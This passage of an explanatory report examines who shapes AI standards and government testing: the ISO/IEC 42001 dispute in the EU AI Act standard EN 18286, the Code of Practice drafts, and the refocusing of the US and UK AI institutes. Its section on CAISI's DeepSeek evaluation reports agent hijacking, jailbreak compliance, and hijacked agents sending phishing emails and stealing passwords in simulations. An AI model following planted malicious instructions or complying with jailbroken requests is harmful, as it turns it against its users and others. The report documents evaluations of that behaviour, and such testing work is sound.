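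Outsiders can still compare a draft that went out for public comment with the published standard. For example, CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality-management standard for the AI Act, covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The summary of the published version in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* leaves out "improvement". The two texts alone don't show why. A company may have wanted to avoid an open-ended duty to improve, or someone may have noticed that Article 17 of the Act, which the standard supports, doesn't mention improvement.

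The test also misses influence that leaves no change to trace. For example, if no consumer organisation attends a working group, perhaps nobody will ever propose a limit on error rates.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. Top management must adopt a policy and assign responsibilities, staff must assess risks, and the organisation must audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it does all this. The certificate applies to the organisation, so a developer of CV software can hold one even if nobody outside the company has tested the software.

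Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, and one option for JTC 21 was to reuse ISO/IEC 42001. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An anonymous expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory there was a "big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard. The motive is clear, since a company that already followed it would have had little to change. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. They could want this without wanting weak rules, because running two quality systems is expensive.

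Hallensleben also explained the main objection, which is that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. Article 17 requires things that a general management standard has no reason to contain, such as a strategy for complying with the Act that includes how the provider will have each system's conformity assessed. According to webinar slides from BSI (2026), neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, covers this.

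The committee eventually agreed to start a new project and go through the text line by line, departing from the international standard only where it had to. The Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start by more than a year. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the starting date as 16 October 2024, about 17 months after the Commission's request. The dispute may not explain the whole 17 months, since the Act became law only in August 2024.

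Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO and IEC. If so, the tactic had little success with EN 18286, which was the first of the AI Act standards to be finished. This dispute therefore can't explain why the others were even later.

The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. It found that the two texts differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. CEN has issued ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft European standard, according to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, but adopting it would not by itself give companies a presumption of conformity.

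The companies therefore seem to have sought a result they did not get, though they may have kept some wording from ISO/IEC 42001. Notes in the October 2025 draft identify at least five passages as modified from that standard and one, on documenting failures to meet requirements, as identical. Most of these passages cover routine matters, such as the duties of top management. ISO gives its management standards a common core text on such subjects, so a different editor would probably have produced much the same wording.

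It is equally hard to credit the companies' opponents with the result, because the Commission would probably have refused to cite ISO/IEC 42001 even if nobody on the committee had objected.

### Two definitions of risk

In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty. An organisation normally judges that effect by its own objectives. A bank's objectives might include profit, a good reputation and obeying the law, so a new product that could make or lose a lot of money is risky in this sense.

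The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The relevant harm is mainly to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider's profits do not count.

Suppose a company finds that its CV software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. The software rejects about 90 qualified people a year who had been ill or had cared for a child. Fixing this would cost €400,000. The company's lawyers put the chance of a successful claim at 5% and its cost at €2 million.

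| | Risk to the company's objectives, if only money counts | Risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | The company loses a court case | Qualified people lose a chance of a job, possibly through discrimination |
| How likely it is | 5% | Almost certain |
| How bad it is | €2 million, or €100,000 on average | About 90 people a year |
| What the company does | Leaves the fault, because correcting it costs four times as much | Corrects it if this is technically feasible |

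The definitions don't always lead to different decisions. A company that made equal treatment one of its objectives could correct the fault under ISO's definition too. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider this in its risk assessment. But it gives the organisation more freedom than the Act does to decide how much those effects count. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", which is still open to interpretation.

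The October 2025 draft uses the Act's approach for risks from the AI system. It has a separate clause on risks to the quality system itself, such as a shortage of trained staff, and a note warning providers not to confuse the two.

The anonymous expert thought that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights, and said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the question came up in JTC 21. The definition comes from the common text that ISO and IEC wrote for management standards on every subject from food safety to information security, so its presence doesn't show that companies put it there. ISO and IEC's much older definition for product safety, in ISO/IEC Guide 51, is almost the same as the Act's. SC 42 could have used that one, but people who write management standards normally start from the management definition.

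A consumer or union representative might have objected earlier. Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, and that taking part would double the resources they need. The absence of these representatives may have mattered here, though other people in SC 42 could also have objected.

### Did companies turn requirements into recommendations?

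The same expert claimed more broadly that lobbying by technology companies often limited ISO/IEC texts on AI to recommendations, because requirements are expensive for industry.

The claim is plausible, but it depends on one anonymous interview, and the expert gave no example of a clause that companies had weakened. Hallensleben supported it somewhat when he said on the record that many of those involved prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, but this does not show that their preference changed the standards.

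ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the claim very well, because it consists largely of requirements and its editor worked for Microsoft. Companies can benefit from requirements they already meet, particularly if a certificate helps them win customers. They might resist requirements that would force them to change a product, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains few of those.

Some ISO/IEC texts on AI were also never likely to contain requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management guide written as recommendations. The drafters could have made the AI version stricter only by departing from that guide.

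Like ISO and IEC standards, the October 2025 European draft includes recommendations, among them an annex on consulting people whose rights an AI system could affect. A provider "should" consult them directly, starting before it designs the system, and can use the consultation to decide what level of risk is acceptable. That could give job applicants a say in the most contested question the Act leaves open. But the annex is only informative, so a provider could ignore it and still conform to the draft.

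A company may have argued for this, the drafters may have doubted that Article 17 allowed them to require consultation, or nobody may have proposed a requirement. To find out, a researcher would need the earlier working drafts and the comments on them. Even these might not identify the companies involved, because ISO's comment forms record which national body sent a comment but not its writer's employer.

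### What consumer, union and equality bodies can point to

The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Civil society experts in JTC 21 also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference to the protection of fundamental rights. Neither the announcement nor the experts named a clause that changed as a result. Confidentiality rules make it harder for the experts to be specific, so the lack of examples doesn't show that they achieved nothing.

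Parts of the October 2025 draft match the interests of groups that took part. The children's rights organisation 5Rights was active in JTC 21, according to the European Commission. In the draft, the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends partly on whether the people affected are under 18. This is weak evidence of 5Rights' influence, because Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to consider people under 18. The draft's advice to make consultations suitable for people of different ages is better evidence, since the Act doesn't require that, but the advice appears only in the informative annex.

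Equinet, a network of European equality bodies (public bodies that help people who have suffered discrimination), was also active. The draft lets a provider consult bodies that enforce fundamental rights when it checks how well it has controlled risks. It describes these bodies in almost the same words as Article 77 of the Act, which gives them access to providers' documents. Equinet may have asked for the reference, but the drafters could easily have taken the wording from the Act themselves.

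Trade unions would presumably welcome the draft's passage on reporting concerns, which recommends that a provider's reporting system allow anonymous reports, cover contractors as well as employees, and protect people from reprisals. The passage is still weak, because a provider "can" set up a reporting system but doesn't have to. According to the draft, the passage is adapted from one in ISO/IEC 42001. So one of the clauses most useful to workers came from a standard that a Microsoft employee edited, in a committee where unions had little presence.

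### Benchmarks and black boxes

Two SC 42 standards cite benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons as examples of standardised testing: ISO/IEC 42119-2, on testing AI systems throughout their life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42119-3, on checking that they meet their specifications and suit their purpose. The consortium's members include large technology companies and universities. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models.

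This case meets more of the test than most do. MLCommons took part in the committee's technical work and wanted recognition for its benchmarks, and the published texts mention them. But MLPerf was already widely used, so the drafters might have cited it even if nobody from MLCommons had attended. The texts also cite MLPerf as an example, so they don't require developers to run it or meet a particular score.

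MLCommons's work on ISO/IEC 42119-8 could matter more. The draft covers what makes a good benchmark and how to assess the quality of generative AI, including its safety. MLCommons makes its own safety benchmark, AILuminate, so it is helping to write criteria that could be used to judge its own product. It also knows a lot about how benchmarks fail. To see whether its interest shaped the text, a reader could look for criteria that AILuminate meets and rival benchmarks don't.

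Alan Winfield, who chaired the IEEE group writing the 7001 standard on transparency, worked for a university. In 2017 he and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would record what a robot sensed and did, so that investigators could find out why it had hurt someone. IEEE 7001 sets several levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. The levels for investigators depend largely on what the system records.

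In this case, a public proposal came before the standard, and the standard's text reflects it. Winfield probably had some influence, especially as he chaired the group. However, flight recorders were a familiar model, so another engineer might well have suggested something similar.

### The Code of Practice

Influence is easier to trace in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because its drafters published successive versions. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

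The Code's treatment of discrimination changed noticeably between versions. This change matters because companies that sign the Code must assess certain "systemic" risks from their most advanced models.

| Version | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is on the main list of systemic risks, with cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Third draft, March 2025 | It has moved to a list of further risks that companies may consider |
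| Final Code, July 2025 | It is not among the four risks that companies must always assess, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others |

Civil society groups publicly objected to the third draft, and the final version partly addressed their objections, although it did not restore discrimination to the main list. The public demand and the change that followed are better evidence of influence than anything available for EN 18286.

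It is less clear that companies caused the earlier change. They could have pushed for it in their workshops, and a shorter list would mean less work for them. But Google's public complaints in February 2025, for example, were about copyright and outside testing of models. Companies may have raised discrimination in private, which the published drafts would not show.

There was also a legal argument for moving it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Simple software can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably doesn't qualify. But the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and a model that millions of people use can spread discrimination much further than one employer's software. The drafters could have accepted either reading without pressure from anyone.

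Companies didn't get everything they wanted from the Code, and Meta refused to sign it. Public drafts can show such gains and losses, but not what people said in the workshops.

### Other reasons why standards look as they do

European standards bodies habitually adopt international standards, which explains much of the overlap between the two. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC standards, and the organisations' agreements give priority to international work that meets European needs. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts, a share that would be fairly ordinary in most other fields.

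Companies can still influence European standards indirectly, through the international standards that European committees copy. The Observatory found editors' names for seven ISO/IEC standards on AI, and six of these editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. If they shaped the international text, a European committee that copies it will also copy their choices. The Observatory concludes that the companies set the framework for Europe's standards. However, similarity between the texts shows only that they have a common origin, not which passages reflect what the editors' employers wanted.

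Lack of time probably makes borrowing more common. A committee as far behind schedule as JTC 21 will be glad of any usable text, and companies often have it. A committee that borrows text because it is short of time may therefore still be influenced by the companies that supplied it.

Gornet offers another explanation for vague standards in her thesis, although she too thinks large companies have too much influence. She found that standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by staying general, and so repeat earlier ethics charters. For example, members who can't agree on how to measure fairness can usually agree that it is important. The Act's broad scope adds to the vagueness, because one standard has to cover CV software, medical devices and much else.

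She also argues that AI standards should not try to set thresholds for fundamental rights. Companies may benefit when a standard has no threshold, but people with no commercial interest can oppose thresholds on principle, for instance because they think a court or parliament should decide how much discrimination is too much. Independent drafters also do not always produce clear rules. Academics played a leading part in the Code of Practice, yet the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret just one of its commitments, which concerns who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

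Gornet proposes a remedy that would help to test these explanations, which is to write separate standards for particular uses of AI. If the same mix of people wrote a standard for CV software alone and it set out precise tests, the broad scope of the current standards would probably be the main reason for their vagueness. If the new standard were just as vague, it would be more reasonable to suspect the companies of causing the vagueness.

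## Who decides what the government institutes measure?

Governments decide what their AI institutes measure, and the outside organisations that work with the institutes have no vote. In early 2025, the US and British governments shifted their institutes' focus away from bias and towards security. The US institute's consortium kept most of its members throughout, which suggests that political direction affected the institute's focus more than membership did.

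### How a test gets chosen

If a civil rights group in the NIST consortium wanted the US institute, now called CAISI, to test whether chatbots treat men's and women's CVs alike, it would have to persuade officials.

Congress gives NIST broad tasks, so the same law can support very different programmes. For example, NIST cites a 2020 AI law as one basis for the consortium's new focus on innovation and adoption. The president and the commerce secretary set priorities within the law. The institute's director then chooses projects, and the research staff choose the questions, the models to compare and what counts as a failure.

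AI companies can refuse to give an institute an unreleased model, but they can't easily stop it from testing one that anyone can buy or download. The public can comment on drafts of the institute's guidance, but usually not on which models it should test next.

The group's request would probably fail now. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's evaluations of national-security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Staff would have trouble fitting tests of CVs into that mandate.

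### What changed in Washington

NIST changed the consortium's agreement with its members within about two months of President Trump's inauguration. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a March 2025 WIRED article, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

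The new wording changes what a bias test would measure. A fairness test might compare how a model ranks identical CVs from men and women, while a test for ideological bias might compare its answers about Republican and Democratic politicians.

The wording probably came from the White House, since an executive order that January had called for AI systems "free from ideological bias". Stella Biderman, head of EleutherAI, a non-profit that worked with the institute, also thought so, and believed the institute needed the rewrite to survive. WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House was directly involved, or whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work.

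In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, in a statement quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy.

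The change was less dramatic than Lutnick's statement suggests. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities and kept "safety" in its name. The institute had already studied cyberattacks and biological weapons under President Biden.

The 2026 renaming of CAISI to CAISSI seems to have changed even less, since the mandate is much the same with "SI" in place of "AI". The renaming followed an executive order to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey that order.

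### The consortium's new task groups

In May 2026, NIST widened the consortium's scope to measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The table compares the six new task groups with the consortium's earlier work.

| Subject | Original consortium | Since May 2026 |
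|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Groups on capability evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | A group on evaluation methods, and one writing "zero drafts" of standards on testing |
| Risks | A group on managing the risks of generative AI | A group developing tools to assess risks and impacts |
| Chemical and biological security | A task group | The same group, restarted |
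| Synthetic content | A group | No group |
| Documentation | No group | A group writing templates for documenting data, models and tests |
| Flaws in language models | No separate group | A group on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks |

Much of the technical work could therefore continue. The clearest loss is the group on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Another group still covers misinformation, but it works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to make language models useful for intelligence analysis. The tests that suit an analyst who needs a reliable summary may be quite different from those that suit a voter who sees a fake video.

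NIST also wants the consortium to promote the use of American AI, which could be awkward if an American product performs badly in its tests. When NIST first called for members in 2023, it instead asked for help with "safe and trustworthy AI".

FedScoop reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much the members' daily work has changed.

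### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

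Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) treats the British and American changes as part of the same shift. That fairly describes what ministers were saying, but the headline overstates the change in Britain. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and the tests it published in 2024 had already focused on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. The institute has since studied how well chatbots can change people's political opinions, a subject closely related to disinformation.

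### Politics or membership?

The American changes are a partial natural experiment. The goals changed soon after a new president took office, in the direction he had asked for. If the mix of consortium members had determined the goals, they should have stayed roughly the same, since NIST gave the consortium's size as more than 280 organisations in both March 2025 and May 2026, and existing members could stay if they signed an amendment.

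There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison:

- The members never had a vote, so the result says little about JTC 21 or SC 42, where members draft the text and countries vote on it.
- The institute's director left in early 2025 and NIST lost dozens of employees, so new staff may have had different priorities of their own.
- Companies may have influenced the administration directly, without using the consortium.
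- AI models became much better at hacking during this period, which would have been a good reason for any government to test for it.

Britain avoids one of these problems because the same party governed before and after the change. But its institute has no comparable consortium, so we can't tell from the British case whether members would have made a difference. British ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, or thought that existing equality and data-protection regulators should deal with bias.

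### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek is probably the best example of a government shaping what an institute tests. Two months earlier, the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, including whether they repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. The DeepSeek evaluation included that test.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

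| Measure | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Whether the gap matters for simpler work |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | How the other US models compared |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | How often this happens outside a simulation |
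| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Results with other jailbreaking techniques |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Whether US models repeat misleading American narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025 | Whether the users were at risk |

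The political test is the easiest to criticise because it checks only for Chinese propaganda, so a model that repeated every false claim by the US government could still get a perfect score. The cost comparison is also selective. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini, a small, low-priced OpenAI model.

Lutnick drew a broader conclusion than the tests could support. He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But a hospital in Kenya, for example, would rely on foreign AI whichever model it chose. If it downloaded DeepSeek and ran it on its own computers, it might keep more control over patients' data than if it sent the data to an American company. The open-source developer Eric Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare.

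The security findings are harder to dismiss, because hijacked agents in the simulations sent phishing emails and stole passwords, which would worry a business in any country. CAISI also included gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download, so the comparison wasn't only between open and closed models. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) defended this work because it helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese products.

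CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is some evidence that CAISI doesn't suppress results that favour China. NIST published scores in which the DeepSeek model got 97% on one mathematics test and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 92%.

In the same evaluation, the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the benchmark. DeepSeek trailed by seven points on a public software-engineering test (74% to 81%) and by 34 points on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built itself (44% to 78%). CAISI had a good reason to use a private test, since developers can train their models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders can't easily check whether the private questions happen to suit American models.

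NIST published a "CCP alignment score" when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It did not list political content among the five subjects of its later V4 evaluation. NIST may therefore measure political content in some evaluations and not others, even though the Action Plan asked for it.

National interest may have had more effect on which models got a public report. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the American institute became CAISI in 2025, the model evaluations in NIST's list of CAISI's work have apparently all been of Chinese models, though some include American ones for comparison. Differences in access could also explain part of this, because anyone can download the Chinese models, while American companies share unreleased models under agreements that may restrict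 what CAISI can publish.

### Secret tests and paused reports

Some of the government's testing criteria are now secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Budd's letter, these agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

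Publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers, but secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the agencies have the capacity for the work, because CISA has lost a third of its staff.

The administration has been just as secretive about the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. In August it disclosed neither the testing metrics nor a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

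Officials also told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. One of these officials was the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Budd asked for publication to continue, and in August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the public no longer saw results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* called the pause censorship of a civilian agency.

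The pause has been only partial. NIST's list includes assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the pause began, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, but ABC News was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Did companies influence the tests?

There is little public evidence that companies chose the institutes' tests, and some evidence that they failed to get what they wanted. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI about a week before news of the pause. The government has also imposed its own priorities on the companies. Axios reported that the renegotiated testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan.

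In the DeepSeek evaluation, a company's wishes and the government's coincided. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese state subsidised and controlled DeepSeek, and it proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Its submission was one of more than 10,000 public comments that informed the Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026). OpenAI could expect to benefit from a report that its competitor was unsafe. But DeepSeek's success had already alarmed much of Washington, so the government might well have ordered the evaluation anyway.

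Developers may also have influenced the timing of tests. The June order provides for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before wider release, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. A shorter period suits companies that want to launch quickly, though officials might have shortened it for their own reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the framework as a collaboration with developers, so they had a chance to argue for terms they wanted.

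Companies can also appeal directly to senior politicians. Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Elon Musk had even better access in early 2025. His company xAI signed an agreement with the institute while he was leading a cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute's staff, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). This was a serious conflict of interest, but there's no sign that he changed any tests. The institute survived partly because Congress and much of the technology industry supported it.

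The terms under which companies provide their models would help show who decides what the institutes measure, but they have become harder to examine. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What public comments change

NIST often asks for comments on its drafts, but nobody seems to have systematically studied how the comments changed its documents. Such a study would be easier than one of JTC 21, because the drafts are public and NIST publishes many of the comments.

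The second draft of the institute's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, from January 2025, put more emphasis than the first on open models and on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with, for instance, a search engine. Supporters of open models had argued for this approach, so their comments may have influenced the change. But another Commerce Department agency had recommended it in July 2024, and the institute could have followed that advice even if no one had commented.

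The next opportunity to comment is on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do, which is open until 22 February 2027. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, and 15% can with a chatbot. A developer might describe the uplift as five percentage points, while a critic might call it a 50% increase. Guidance that recommends one of these measures could affect whether a model seems safe to release.

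### From an institute to a formal standard

Zero drafts, which NIST submits to standards bodies, are the most direct route from its work to a formal standard. The experts on SC 42 can rewrite any zero draft sent to them, but if it contains tests of accuracy and none of fairness, someone on the committee will have to propose a fairness test and persuade the others to add it.

NIST staff also help companies develop standards. CAISI's mandate includes working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Delegates from other countries may therefore be wary of an American draft, even if it is technically good.

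An institute's tests and methods can also gain influence without a committee vote, at least at first. CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. If suppliers have to do well on CAISI's tests to win federal contracts, those tests could matter as much to them as a formal standard. The international network of institutes has also published a list of key practices for evaluating AI, which a standards committee could use.

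A government text can quickly become a standard. In January 2025, Britain's technology department, which houses the AI Security Institute, published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification within about three months.

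## What do studies of other standards committees show?

Studies of other standards committees suggest that influence comes mainly from doing a lot of the work, which large companies can most easily afford. There is less evidence that committees treat a company's proposal more favorably than a charity's.

### Why other fields have better evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and it publicly archives its drafts and its working groups' emails. Researchers can see when someone proposed a text, how often it was revised, who objected and, from the email addresses, roughly who employed the participants. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, publishes the names of the companies behind each proposal. Its database holds more than 150,000 decisions on proposed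 changes from 2004 to 2013 alone.

The number of decisions a committee has made matters as much as its openness. If a Microsoft employee edits one AI standard and it turns out vague, the reason could be the employer, the subject or the deadline. With a thousand standards, a researcher can compare ones on similar subjects written by different mixes of people. JTC 21 has finished only one harmonised standard, so nobody could do this for the AI Act yet, even with full access to the committee's papers.

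The dissertation *The Politics of International Standardization* introduces a new database on how ISO develops standards and argues that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process.

### Who gets their technology adopted?

In 1990, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first statistical studies of how committees choose between rival technologies. According to *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen 2005), they found that a technology was more likely to be chosen if large firms sponsored it, if its sponsors submitted a lot of written technical material, and if powerful buyers supported it. Technical superiority and the number of existing users made no significant difference.

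Quality may still matter. Engineers often disagree about which technology is better, so any measure of superiority is rough and can hide a real effect. The committees were choosing technologies that had to work together, which usually means picking one, but a committee on AI fairness can avoid the choice by listing five measures and letting the developer decide.

Aija Leiponen, an economist, studied the companies that wrote the specifications for third-generation (3G) mobile networks at 3GPP. In August 2000, 3GPP had 338 members, including regional subsidiaries of the same companies, but only 58 firms supported any of that year's proposals for new work. Every proposal needed at least four supporters, so having allies helped. Only 42 firms requested changes to approved specifications in 2001 and 2002, and Ericsson submitted 364 requests in its own name. Leiponen thought most of the other members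 probably came to learn what the leading companies were planning, as many people on the AI committees seem to do.

A 2005 study examined whether companies gained influence at 3GPP by meeting in other industry groups. Motorola, for example, belonged to 35 wireless industry associations and standards bodies in 2002. In a smaller group, a few companies can agree on a proposal before the rest of the industry sees it. The study found that companies with more of these outside connections had more influence at 3GPP, even after adjusting for their size and patents. But it compared companies over a single short period, so the explanation could be that successful companies join more groups.

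To get closer to the cause, Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed companies over time and used two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. When consortia merge, their members gain contacts whether or not they had a proposal to promote, so if they then contribute more at 3GPP, the contacts are a more likely reason. She found that taking part in consortia increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and that contacts made there helped them change existing ones. The evidence on private alliances between companies is weaker. In a 2006 working paper with the same title, she wrote only that they "may" help with change requests.

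These results come from counting proposals and requests, so a request that corrects a small error may count as much as one that helps a company sell phones. They also compare companies only with one another, so they can't show how a consumer group would have fared. Still, AI companies have their own industry groups, such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body. A list of SC 42's members would not show what they had already agreed in those groups.

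### Commercial interests and delay

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) reports that commercial interests slowed the IETF down. The share of its participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993, when the internet was still largely an academic project, to more than 80% by 2001.

In Simcoe's explanation, everyone gains from having a standard, but the company whose technology becomes the standard gains more. It avoids redesigning its products and may be able to charge the others for using its patents. The others therefore have a reason to hold out for their own technology, and they will hold out longer if winning is worth more or if the winner has no good way to compensate them.

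He tested this on 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he calculated the share of organisations on its email list with addresses ending in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". He also measured how long each draft took from its first version to its last.

Groups full of company employees might be slower only because their subjects are harder. To test this, Simcoe used a second kind of document as a control. IETF groups also publish informational and experimental texts, which go through the same procedure but which nobody has to follow, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder subjects were the only cause of the delay, commercial groups should take longer on both kinds of document.

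The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works:

| Commercial share of the group | Standards | Other documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 days | 550 days | 50 days |
| 90% | 864 days | 580 days | 284 days |

In a 2010 manuscript, Simcoe estimated that the time difference between the two kinds of document grows by 7.8 days for each percentage point increase in the commercial share. The share rose by about 30 points, which corresponds to 234 days, so he concluded that the rise added nearly eight months to a typical standard. Standards took a little over two years on average. His other methods of comparing the two kinds of document gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, and the lowest figure came from comparisons within the same working group.

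The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing new products. It was smaller or absent for the older technology that moves data around the network.

Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer by most of Simcoe's estimates. He suggests that these authors had less to trade. A company can offer a rival a patent licence, or support for its proposal in another group, but a university researcher working on one standard usually can't. These authors may also have had less time, though that should have slowed their informational documents as well.

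The study measures delay and does not show whose technology won. A longer argument may also produce a better standard. Email addresses are also a rough guide to people's interests, since a freelance consultant with her own .com address counts as commercial no matter who pays her.

The delay that reportedly followed the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with Simcoe's explanation, but it's only one case.

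### Whose comments changed ISO 26000?

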